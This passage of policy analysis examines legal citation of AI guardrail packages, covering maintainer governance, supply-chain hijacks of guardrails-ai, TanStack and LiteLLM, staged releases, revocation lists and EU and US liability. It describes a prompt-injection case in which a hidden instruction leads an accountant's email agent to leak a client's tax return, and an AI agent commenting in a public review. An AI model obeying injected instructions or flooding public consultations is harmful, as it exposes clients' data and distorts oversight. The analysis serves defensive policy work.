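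Here the Act itself showed what the rule should have protected, so people could compare the proposed text with the Act rather than with their own preferences. The companies may not have intended to weaken the law, since ISO expects its standards to use its general definition of risk. Either way, the committee and the Commission caught the problem. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, noting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. If an authority cited a package straight from a repository, the package would get no such review unless the authority did it.

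### Who can change a package

Microsoft added a governance file to its toolkit in April 2026. Under its rules, only Microsoft's maintainers look after the core packages, including the policy engine. Outsiders must discuss a proposed change to the core in public and get a maintainer's approval before submitting code. They have more freedom in a separate area for connections to other software, although maintainers review those contributions too.

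The accompanying list named one maintainer, project lead Imran Siddique. Existing maintainers nominate new ones, and the lead approves them. Maintainers make technical decisions and can amend the governance rules by agreement among themselves. The rules provide no appeal to anyone else.

The Agent Governance Toolkit holds monthly office hours that are open to everyone and more frequent meetings for maintainers and reviewers, according to its *Community* page. A patients' association could therefore attend the office hours and ask for a stricter rule, but if the maintainers refused, it could only ask again.

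This is a common way to run a young open-source project, and a company responsible for the security of its code has good reasons to control who changes it. That control becomes a problem when the code has legal force, because the company can then decide questions that affect its own customers and competitors.

Outsiders can write validators for Guardrails AI, but the company controls the hub that lists them, and it set the timetable for closing the old registry.

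MCP, the common standard for connecting models to tools, belongs to the AAIF. It is a protocol, not a guardrail package, but it gives some idea of what a foundation can change. One MCP working group has two maintainers, one from Amazon's cloud business and one from Anthropic, so no single employer controls which changes they merge. Anyone may take part, and the maintainers must document their decisions publicly and discuss objections. This is much closer to the consensus procedures that OMB asks for, but the two people who can merge changes both work for companies that sell AI services.

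### Microsoft's search for a foundation

Microsoft said in April 2026 that it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation. By 20 April, the Agent Governance Toolkit (2026) project had proposals open with several foundations, including the AAIF and two other parts of the Linux Foundation. On 26 April, Siddique applied for the entry-level "sandbox" stage at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is also part of the Linux Foundation.

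OpenSSF requires at least three maintainers from at least two organisations. After a reviewer called the submission "a bit misleading", Siddique (2026) acknowledged in *Propose Agent Governance Toolkit for Sandbox stage* that the application had wrongly listed outside contributors as maintainers. Siddique corrected the list to three people, all from Microsoft, and said the project did not yet meet the requirement. A later revision listed six maintainers from four organisations. This would be a real change if the new maintainers could merge changes to the core packages, which the April rules allowed only Microsoft to do.

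The reviewer also asked about the parallel application to the AAIF, since a project can join only one foundation. Siddique answered that Microsoft wanted to hear from both foundations. The OpenSSF application was still open on 20 May.

One account that commented on the application turned out to be an AI agent. It praised Siddique's corrections and advised him on how to win the committee's confidence, but its advice about the process was speculation, and a reviewer told it to leave. Allied Tube and its partners had to spend more than $100,000 to bring 230 voters to a meeting, but a company could now use AI agents to fill a public discussion with supportive comments for almost nothing. An authority that relies on such discussions as evidence of consensus would have to know who is taking part.

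The toolkit may have been too new for the AAIF. According to Surtani (2026), the foundation's old entry requirements included wide use in production and a diverse group of maintainers, which new projects could rarely show. In September the foundation announced a sandbox stage for promising early projects. In October it added four projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, but not the toolkit (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). Eight months after Microsoft said it hoped to move the toolkit, it does not appear to have done so.

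A move to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) would reduce Microsoft's control but might not give the public much more. The foundation's technical committee, which reviews applications from new projects, has one representative from each of the eight top-tier members, all of which are companies, including Microsoft. These companies compete, which would make a repeat of *Hydrolevel* harder. But most of them sell or build AI agents, so they may agree to keep the rules for agents light. An accountant's client would have no seat at either Microsoft or the AAIF.

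### The right to copy the code

Supporters of open source can reply that none of this matters much, because anyone who dislikes a maintainer's decisions can copy the code and change it. This worked when HashiCorp tightened Terraform's licence. Other companies copied the last open version, and the Linux Foundation took on the copy as OpenTofu. Maintainers can lose users this way, which gives them a good reason to listen to those users.

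But the threat of a better copy puts pressure on Microsoft only if users are free to switch to it. A firm that switches from the cited version loses the protection the citation gives, and if the law makes that version compulsory, switching is illegal. A stronger citation therefore reduces the pressure on Microsoft.

In practice, the right to copy a guardrail package is useful only to whoever runs the software. An accountant's client could publish a copy with a stricter email rule but couldn't install it on the accountant's agent. The firms that can switch might prefer a more lenient copy, so competition between copies could weaken the rule as easily as improve it.

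An authority could keep some pressure on the maintainer by giving the same legal status to any copy that proves at least as protective, as the Coast Guard does with newer equipment standards. It could also make its own copy, correct the gap at example.org and cite that version. The MIT licence allows this, but the authority would need engineers to maintain the copy, as it would if it had written the check itself. Neither remedy would work for a guard model that a vendor runs on its own servers, because nobody outside the company can copy the model.

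### A register of refused changes

To find out whether a maintainer favours certain interests, an authority needs to see which changes the maintainer has refused. Public repositories already keep most rejected changes visible, along with the author's username, the date and the discussion. They are a less reliable record of who employs the author, and they don't show what people agreed in private. In the boiler case, James's role stayed hidden for four years, even though ASME investigated.

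As a condition of citing a package, the authority could require the maintainer to keep a public register of every proposed change to the cited rules. Each entry would name the author, the author's employer and any client who paid for the work. It would also record who decided on the change, their reasons, and how the change would affect verdicts on a fixed set of test cases. The register should include requests written in ordinary language, since otherwise it would mostly record what programmers wanted. It should also include the maintainer's answers to questions about what a rule means, because the *Hydrolevel* case began with such an answer. Finally, it should identify who wrote the first draft of each rule. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in AI standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies with an existing internal policy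 "can set the frame" by offering it as a starting point.

Companies may object to disclosing this much. The Commission rejected applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude AI providers whose expertise the committee needs. A register avoids that problem, since company engineers could still propose and decide on changes if they disclosed whom they worked for.

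The authority could not prove capture just by counting refusals. A maintainer might accept more proposals from vendors because vendors' engineers write better code. To check whether quality explains the refusals, the authority could show a sample of refused proposals, with names removed, to a panel that includes firms, independent engineers and the people the rule protects. Suppose the sample contains 40 proposals to block more emails and 40 to block fewer. If the panel would have accepted 25 of the stricter proposals but only 5 of the looser ones, the maintainer has probably been favouring firms that want fewer restrictions. If it would have accepted about 15 of each, the maintainer may be cautious or short of time.

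The register would still leave out changes that nobody proposed. Most of an accountant's clients will never have heard of the email rule, so they won't have asked Microsoft to change it. The authority would have to ask some of them which emails they want an agent to stop, and compare their answers with what the rule does.

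## What happens when a release is hijacked or faulty

A register of proposed changes does not protect against someone who publishes a new version without proposing it first. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker did this to guardrails-ai, the Python package that contains Guardrails AI's framework. The attacker's version appeared on PyPI as 0.10.1 and looked like a routine update to 0.10.0, the latest genuine version.

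### The attack on guardrails-ai

OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the project's own advisory in *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026). Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the whole project, so nobody could install any version from there. The maintainers told users to go back to 0.10.0, which they had to fetch from the project's GitHub repository. They advised anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised and replace every password and key it could reach. Guardrails AI cancelled all the keys to its hub at 2 p.m. on 13 May. In June, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) listed a new unaffected version, 0.10.2.

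The attack began with a stolen access token, a password that lets software act on someone's GitHub account. According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which cites the project's security advisory, the token belonged to an employee. The attacker used it to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories, and those jobs exposed the secrets the company used for publishing. GitHub describes the same pattern in other attacks, where an intruder adds a job that collects a repository's stored secrets and sends them out. PyPI (2025) had warned the previous November that researchers were finding long-lived publishing credentials in GitHub repositories, some still valid.

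SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) compared version 0.10.1 with 0.10.0 and found 15 added lines in one file and no other change. Whenever a program loaded the package on a Linux machine, these lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and started it. The server became unreachable before SafeDep could recover the second program. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), a record from Google's open-source security team, reports that the malware steals credentials, spreads to every package it can reach and tries to stay on the machine. It attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

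The release therefore left the safety rules unchanged. A firm's validators would have accepted and rejected text as before, and its logs would have looked normal, while another program searched the machine for keys. That program could in principle also have switched off the validators, but none of the advisories reports that it did.

The advisories also don't name any victims. Guardrails AI found no evidence that user data had left through its own systems, but this is weak reassurance because the added lines contacted the attacker's server. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), the official catalogue entry, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation on 8 June, but that doesn't establish how many machines ran the code. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, confirmed that the same campaign had hit it on 11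 May through a different set of packages, TanStack.

A guardrail package is an attractive target because, as Gurucul points out, it often runs in the same environment as API keys and cloud credentials. For example, an accountant's email agent needs access to the mailbox, and malware inside its guardrail could probably get the same access. If a regulator made the package compulsory, the attacker would also know which firms were likely to be running it.

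### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure in July 2024 without any attacker. Its Falcon software watches for intrusions from inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon fairly slowly, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small content files describing what new attacks looked like, and these went to every connected machine without waiting for the customer.

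At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content file. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had been affected, less than 1% of the total. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file didn't help machines that had already crashed and couldn't restart normally. In many cases, staff had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

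CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of content, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The file of 19 July was the first to require a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the file because its checks were written for 21 values.

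Afterwards, CrowdStrike made the program check the length of the list and corrected the validator. The company also began sending content to small groups of machines before releasing it to the rest, let customers control when they received it, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

Most guardrail packages run as ordinary programs, so a similar bug would stop the agent but leave the computer working. But if the email rule's policy engine crashed on every message, a fail-closed host would block all of a firm's outgoing agent email, and a fail-open host would let it all through. If the package were compulsory, this could happen at every firm at once.

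The case also suggests that data updates can do harm. CrowdStrike released program changes slowly and content updates quickly, much as an authority might separate rules from detection patterns, and a content update caused the failure. Daily pattern updates may not need public comment, but they need testing on real installations before they reach everyone.

### Pins, waiting periods and staged releases

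A firm that had pinned guardrails-ai to 0.10.0 would not have received 0.10.1, but many firms don't pin. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) analyses an earlier attack on LiteLLM, a popular tool for calling many companies' models through one interface. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. At LiteLLM's normal rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, there would be about 260,000 installations in that period. The registry concluded that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

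A loose version requirement can also let in a malicious release. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building agents, which is separate from the Agent Governance Toolkit. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that a project that required version 1.26 "or later" could have installed them. Under a regulation that set a minimum version in those words, the malicious 1.26.1 would have counted as compliant.

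Arctic Wolf, another security company, points out that pins don't remove malware already on a machine, so a firm with an infected machine still has to replace its credentials. After the agent-framework attack, Microsoft advised users to rebuild affected systems as well, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

Another defence is to refuse any release until it has been public for a set time. PyPI gives three days as an example. Suppose 10,000 firms each update once a day, at random times, and PyPI removes a malicious release after two hours. The release will reach 10,000 × 2/24, or about 830 firms. If every firm waits until a release has been public for one day, it will reach none. However, urgent fixes will also arrive a day later.

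The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 firms under each method, including staged release, in which a small group (here 5% of firms) gets new versions a day before the rest.

| How firms update | Firms reached in two hours | Time for an urgent fix to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, newest release | About 830 | Up to 1 day |
| Daily, after a one-day wait | 0 | 1 to 2 days |
| Daily, staged with 5% first | About 42 | Up to 1 day for the 5%, 1 to 2 days for the rest |
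| Fixed version pin | 0 | Whenever somebody changes the pin |

Waiting works only if someone finds the problem in the meantime. Outside researchers can often find malware by scanning the files, without any firm having to install them. In the TanStack attack, outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports, however, that the malware might have gone unnoticed far longer if it hadn't accidentally broken some tests. The back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux, was public for about five weeks in early 2024 before it was discovered, so a three-day wait would have made no difference.

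Accidental faults are harder to find by scanning than attacks are. The faulty CrowdStrike file, for example, contained nothing that looked like an attack. Somebody has to run the new version to find such faults, so a staged rollout catches them better than a waiting period does. But an attacker who controls the maintainer's account may also control the maintainer's rollout, and could send the release to everyone at once. The attacker can't change a waiting period set in the firm's own installer, so a firm would do well to have both.

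Legal deadlines can undo these defences. A dynamic reference that requires the latest version would put a firm in breach for waiting even one day. If the law instead made a new version compulsory for everyone on 1 July, many firms would probably switch on 30 June, much like the simultaneous update that hurt CrowdStrike's customers. The authority could spread the dates over several weeks, starting with a few firms that have volunteered to report problems.

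Urgent fixes can be exempt from the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, skip waiting periods for security updates by default. For a compulsory package, the authority could allow the same exception once someone other than the maintainer had looked at the fix.

### What signatures and attestations prove

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a release was built, with details such as the repository, the exact version of the source code and the automated job that built it. Neither shows whether the code is safe.

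InfoQ describes an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for building websites. The attacker copied a TanStack repository and proposed a change that looked harmless. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the attacker's code with more permission than it should have had, and that code planted malicious files in a shared cache that later jobs reuse. When the maintainers merged some unrelated changes, the release job loaded the planted files. The code in them took a temporary publishing token from the job and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

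The attacker published the malicious versions through TanStack's real release process, without stealing its npm tokens, so the versions had valid attestations. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case on npm. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a later hijacked package that also had valid provenance.

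Attestations are more useful against an attacker who bypasses the normal release process. The guardrails-ai attacker published without triggering the project's release job, according to SafeDep. The agent-framework attacker may have done the same, since *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) found no matching release in Microsoft's repository, though nobody had confirmed the cause. The two versions were online for under an hour, and the address used to collect stolen data received at most 50 sets. A firm that accepted only releases with an attestation from the usual job would have rejected both packages' malicious versions.

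That policy requires the project to publish attestations consistently, and many projects don't. Garnet Guard's *A second reviewer for every dependency update* reports how a tool that compares each release with the one before performed on 52 malicious releases. Missing provenance was a warning sign in only 3 of the 52, while 31 had no matching entry in the project's public code history. With all its rules combined, the tool flagged all 52, along with 606 of 18,181 ordinary updates, or about one in 30. Those are good results, but they come from the tool's maker, who knew about most of these attacks when choosing what the tool should look for.

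These tools look for suspicious code, such as new commands that run when a program starts. A hijacker could weaken the email rule with one small edit that allowed an extra domain. The release would contain no malware and contact no strange server. Comparing verdicts on a fixed set of test emails would catch the edit only if one of the emails went to that domain. A person should therefore read every changed line in the rule files before the release takes legal effect.

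Approval by several people also has limits, as the second attack on LiteLLM in 2026 showed. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key in a file that a developer accidentally put in a public repository in May. The company removed the file but didn't cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and then those of two engineers.

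LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish bug fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it, and the project's own pipeline built and published the malware. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded that version about 49,000 times. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials.

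An authority that demands fast corrections could put a maintainer under the same pressure. It should allow enough time for the maintainer's usual approval and ask that the approval include the use of a physical device.

### One shared package or two

If every firm uses the same package, one failure can affect all of them at once. Suppose 10,000 firms use a package that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that all 10,000 are affected in that year is then also 1%. If half the firms instead use a second package with the same 1% chance, and the two packages fail independently, all 10,000 are affected in the same year only if both packages fail, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

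With a second package, the average number of firms affected by a failure stays at 100 a year, but the chance that at least one package fails rises from 1% to 1.99%. Each package failure affects half the firms.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the kind of failure. If a fault stops every accountant's agent in the last week of the tax year, clients have nowhere else to go, so it helps a lot if half the agents still work. It helps less with leaks, because a thousand tax returns leaked in one incident do about as much damage as the same thousand leaked in two, although a single large theft may overwhelm the people who have to respond.

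The 0.01% figure also depends heavily on the packages failing independently, and software packages often share weaknesses. The campaign that hit guardrails-ai also compromised more than 170 npm packages and another PyPI package. The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects use. NeMo Guardrails includes Guardrails AI's validators, so if a regulator approved both packages, both could contain the same faulty validator.

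Even a small shared risk can make it much more likely that both packages fail. If each package's total risk stays at 1%, but 0.1 percentage points of it comes from events that would hit both, such as an attack on a shared dependency, the chance that both fail is about 0.11%. That is eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. Before counting two packages as separate protection, an authority should compare their dependencies, their publishing systems and the people who can release them.

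With two packages, the authority also has twice as many releases to review, and each package may have fewer users looking for its faults. A reasonable compromise would be to let firms choose among a few packages and require every package to accept the same standard input, so that a firm could switch quickly.

### When the law names the dangerous version

Suppose a rule requires firms to run version 2.3 of a recipient check, and researchers find that a specially written address gets past it. Attackers are already using the trick, and the maintainer publishes a fix, version 2.3.1, three hours later. A firm that installs it immediately no longer runs the required version, but a firm that stays on 2.3 may leak its clients' records.

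This could have happened with guardrails-ai even without a hijack. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists a flaw in versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10 that let a malicious data file run code on the user's machine. A second flaw, in the system for installing validators from the hub, affected versions up to 0.6.7. A regulation that required version 0.5.10 would have forced firms to keep both flaws.

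A dynamic reference would have been worse on 11 May, because the latest version was malicious for about two hours. During the quarantine that followed, a firm with a static reference to 0.10.0 could not have downloaded that version from PyPI if it was setting up a new machine that night. A regulation should therefore let firms get the cited files from any source, as long as the digital fingerprints match.

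An emergency waiver would suspend the duty to run version 2.3. Agencies organised for emergencies can act overnight. In January 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. US agencies can also skip public comment on a rule for "good cause". But a data-protection authority may have nobody on duty at night, and the guardrails-ai attack began at 3 a.m. Brussels time. Even LiteLLM took almost an hour longer to remove its malicious container images than its PyPI release, because it had to wake the people with access.

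A standing waiver solves the timing problem because the firm can use it without asking first. American aviation law gives pilots one. In an emergency, they may break a flight rule as far as the emergency requires, but they must explain themselves afterwards if the agency asks. A pilot is on board and shares the danger, however, while a firm might use the waiver as an excuse to switch off a check that slows its agents. The waiver should therefore apply only when the maintainer, the registry or the authority has published a warning about that version. The firm would report using the waiver within a day. Until it had a working replacement for the check, it would turn off the agent's email tool or have a person approve every message.

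If the law already recognises equivalent alternatives, meaning any version that is at least as protective, the firm can install 2.3.1 and prove later that it qualifies. But proof takes time, and nobody will have tested a three-hour-old release properly. The authority could approve some fallbacks in advance, such as the previous version and one unrelated package. Going back to the previous version worked for guardrails-ai because 0.10.0 was clean. It would not work if the flaw had been in the package for years. An unrelated package would help then, but only a firm that had already connected it to its agent could switch in one night. A two-person accountancy probably wouldn't have done so, and would have to turn the email tool off.

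The authority could also publish a revocation list, a signed file of withdrawn versions that every host checks automatically. It would reach all firms at once, including those that don't read security news, and leave no doubt about the legal position. But it would have to be accurate, and existing lists contain mistakes. The text of PYSEC-2026-206 describes 0.10.0 as unaffected, but its machine-readable part marks every version up to 0.10.1 as affected. Software that relied on that part would have rejected the version the maintainers recommended. GitLab's list includes an entry for guardrails-ai that describes an attack a week later on npm charting packages, which looks like a filing error.

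Such an error wastes an engineer's time when it appears in a vulnerability scanner, but in a compulsory revocation list it could stop every agent in the country. The regulator would then be responsible for the outage, as CrowdStrike was for the one its faulty update caused. An attacker who could edit the list could cause the same outage deliberately, or could revoke a good version to push firms towards a bad one.

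The authority can limit this risk by giving the list two separate legal effects. A new entry would immediately free firms from the duty to run the version it names, which does little harm if the entry is wrong. An order to stop using that version would need confirmation by a second official, a check that the fingerprints match the malicious files, and at least one approved fallback that is not on the list. Meeting these conditions might take an hour for a confirmed hijack. Hosts should keep using their last valid copy of the list if they can't reach the authority's server, so that a fault in that server doesn't stop the agents.

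## Who is liable when a cited package fails

Suppose an accountant's email agent reads a message with a hidden instruction and sends a client's tax return to a stranger at example.org. The accountant was running the email rule exactly as a data-protection authority had cited it, and the rule returned "allow". The stranger uses the return to impersonate the client, who loses €20,000. The stranger disappears, so the client looks for somebody else to pay. The candidates are the accountant, the company that built the agent, Microsoft as the package's maintainer, a trade association that endorsed the package, an auditor who checked the installation, and the authority.

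### The accountant

In the EU, the client's best claim is probably against the accountant under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People harmed by a breach of the regulation have a right to compensation, and a firm escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed millions of people's records. It held that a leak alone doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had the burden of proving its security was adequate. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. In 2024 it was stricter, holding that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough in a case where a German electronics shop had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person and recovered them within half an hour.

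The GDPR already gives outside standards modest legal weight. A firm may use an approved code of conduct or a certification to help show that its security was adequate, and authorities consider it when setting fines. But a certificate does not reduce the firm's responsibility. If the email rule had the same status, the accountant could cite it in court, but the gap at example.org would still count against the firm.

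The AI Act would add little to this claim. It puts most of its duties on providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs. An accountant's email agent probably isn't high-risk, and Nugteren observes that many agents fall outside the Act's demanding categories. A deployer that breaks the Act faces a regulator's fine, which doesn't go to the client.

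In the United States, the client would probably sue for negligence or breach of contract. Courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

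Most states treat compliance with a safety regulation similarly, because a regulation normally sets a minimum and can't anticipate everything a particular firm knows. An accountant who had read a public bug report about example.org would have had reason to do more than the rule required. Some legislatures give defendants more protection. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, though the injured person can rebut this by showing the standard was inadequate.

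### The builder and its suppliers

The company that built the agent would have heavier duties under the AI Act if the agent were high-risk, like one that ranks job applicants. Those duties can move to another company, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. AAIF gives the example of a company that connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

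The original provider must then help the new one. Since July, that help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a general-purpose agent company can avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms. A firm that ignores that sentence isn't entitled to the help.

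Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a tool, service or component. The agreement must set out the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. A builder that put Aguardic's policy pack into a recruitment agent would need such an agreement, but one that used Microsoft's open-source toolkit would not, because the requirement excludes tools and components that are public under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page explains that the Act should only encourage developers of these open-source tools to publish documentation, for instance as model cards.

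The exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so whether it covers an open guard model may depend on whether the model is still general-purpose after its developer has trained it to classify content. The exception also doesn't reduce the builder's own duties. Nugteren describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission treats linked modules that serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A builder would therefore be responsible for an open-source guardrail inside its recruitment agent, without any contractual right to help from the people who wrote it.

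In Europe, the builder's main exposure to compensation claims is meant to come from the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a vendor's servers, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules, which matters for agents because they change often.

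Several provisions fit guardrail packages well. A court must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed at that purpose, and the preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. The builder is liable for a defective component it integrated, and the component's manufacturer can be liable too. An attacker's contribution to the harm, as in the hijacking of guardrails-ai, doesn't reduce the builder's liability to the victim, and no contract can exclude that liability.

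Yet the client in the example would probably recover nothing under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. Under its preamble, pure economic loss and infringements of privacy should not by themselves trigger liability. The stolen €20,000 is close to a textbook example of pure economic loss, and the leaked tax return is close to one of a privacy infringement. The result would be different if a violent former partner had found the client's new address in the return and attacked them, or if a faulty guardrail had let a household's agent delete the family photographs.

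ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the losses themselves. The directive treats a company that sells an agent under its own brand as the manufacturer, but it gives victims no claim for the most common financial harms.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped more. It would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over harm from AI, including harms outside the product rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument works for prevention, but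 the AI Act doesn't provide the compensation the client needs.

National delays add to the uncertainty. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria published a draft only on 23 October, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that the government had not sent a bill to parliament after the consultation closed in November. A victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so courts in a country that misses the deadline may continue to apply the old rules for some time.

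### The maintainer

Microsoft releases the toolkit under the MIT licence, which provides it "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for damages in contract or tort. These terms are a strong defence against claims by the builder or the accountant, who accepted the licence when they used the code. The client never accepted it, but an American client who sued Microsoft for negligence would first have to establish that Microsoft owed a duty to strangers. Many states also bar negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

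A commercial licence doesn't always give the user much more protection. Delta Air Lines put its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue several claims, including one for gross negligence. Such caps often don't cover gross negligence, but few accountants could afford a lawsuit like Delta's.

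In the EU, the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". If a manufacturer puts such software into its product, the manufacturer, but not the volunteer who wrote the software, can be liable for the software's defects. It is less clear how the exclusion would apply to Microsoft, because commercial supply can be free of charge under the directive, and Microsoft sells services for building agents alongside its free toolkit.

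The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, has a special category for organisations in this position, called open-source stewards. A steward is a company, foundation or other legal person that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without placing it on the market itself. According to the European Commission, a steward's main duties are to have a cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and the handling of vulnerabilities, to cooperate with the authorities, and to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

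Stewards who break these rules face no administrative fines. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software*. The Commission's July 2026 guidance, summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), assigns responsibility to whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. People who only contribute code have no responsibility. Under the guidance, a company that offers both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free one, but it may count as a manufacturer if it uses free software to make money from its other products. Microsoft could argue that selling support separately doesn't make it a manufacturer, and an authority could point to the managed engine in Foundry as evidence that it is one.

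Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. TechTarget (2026) applies the September date to stewards too, but Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* says the article requiring stewards to report takes effect in December 2027. The second reading seems closer to the Act's text, though a prudent steward would report now.

None of this gives the client a claim. A steward's duties are to the authorities, and they concern cybersecurity. The gap at example.org may not even count as a vulnerability, since the software does what its code specifies. The Act is more useful for regulating builders, who must exercise due diligence over the components they use. The preamble's suggestions are to check a component's history of security updates, look it up in vulnerability databases or run extra tests. If a builder finds a vulnerability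 in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainer and fix the vulnerability in its own product.

### Bodies that endorse a package

American courts have disagreed about whether a body that writes or recommends a standard can be liable to people it has no direct dealings with. William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion in New Jersey in 1984. No direct test for the virus existed, but blood banks could have tested for signs of hepatitis, which would have excluded many infected donors. The American Association of Blood Banks, whose standards most blood banks followed, had advised against such testing. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict that put 30% of the fault on the association. The association had inspected and accredited blood banks, governments had relied on its standards, and in the court's view it had "sought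 and cultivated" its responsibility for the safety of blood.

In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeals court held that a trade association, the National Spa and Pool Institute, took on a duty of reasonable care when it wrote a safety standard for others to rely on. Shawn Meneely had dived from a board into a pool that met the standard, hit the sloping bottom and was paralysed. The institute knew from research that this combination of pool and board could injure some divers, but it neither changed the standard nor warned anyone. The institute later sought bankruptcy protection.

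A federal court in Louisiana reached the opposite result in *Commerce and Industry Insurance v. Grinnell* (1999). Insurers who had paid claims from a warehouse fire blamed the NFPA's sprinkler standards. The court found that the NFPA owed the insurers no duty, because it did not inspect or certify anything and outsiders were free to adopt, change or reject its standards. The court also worried that liability to so many strangers would discourage the NFPA's work on public safety.

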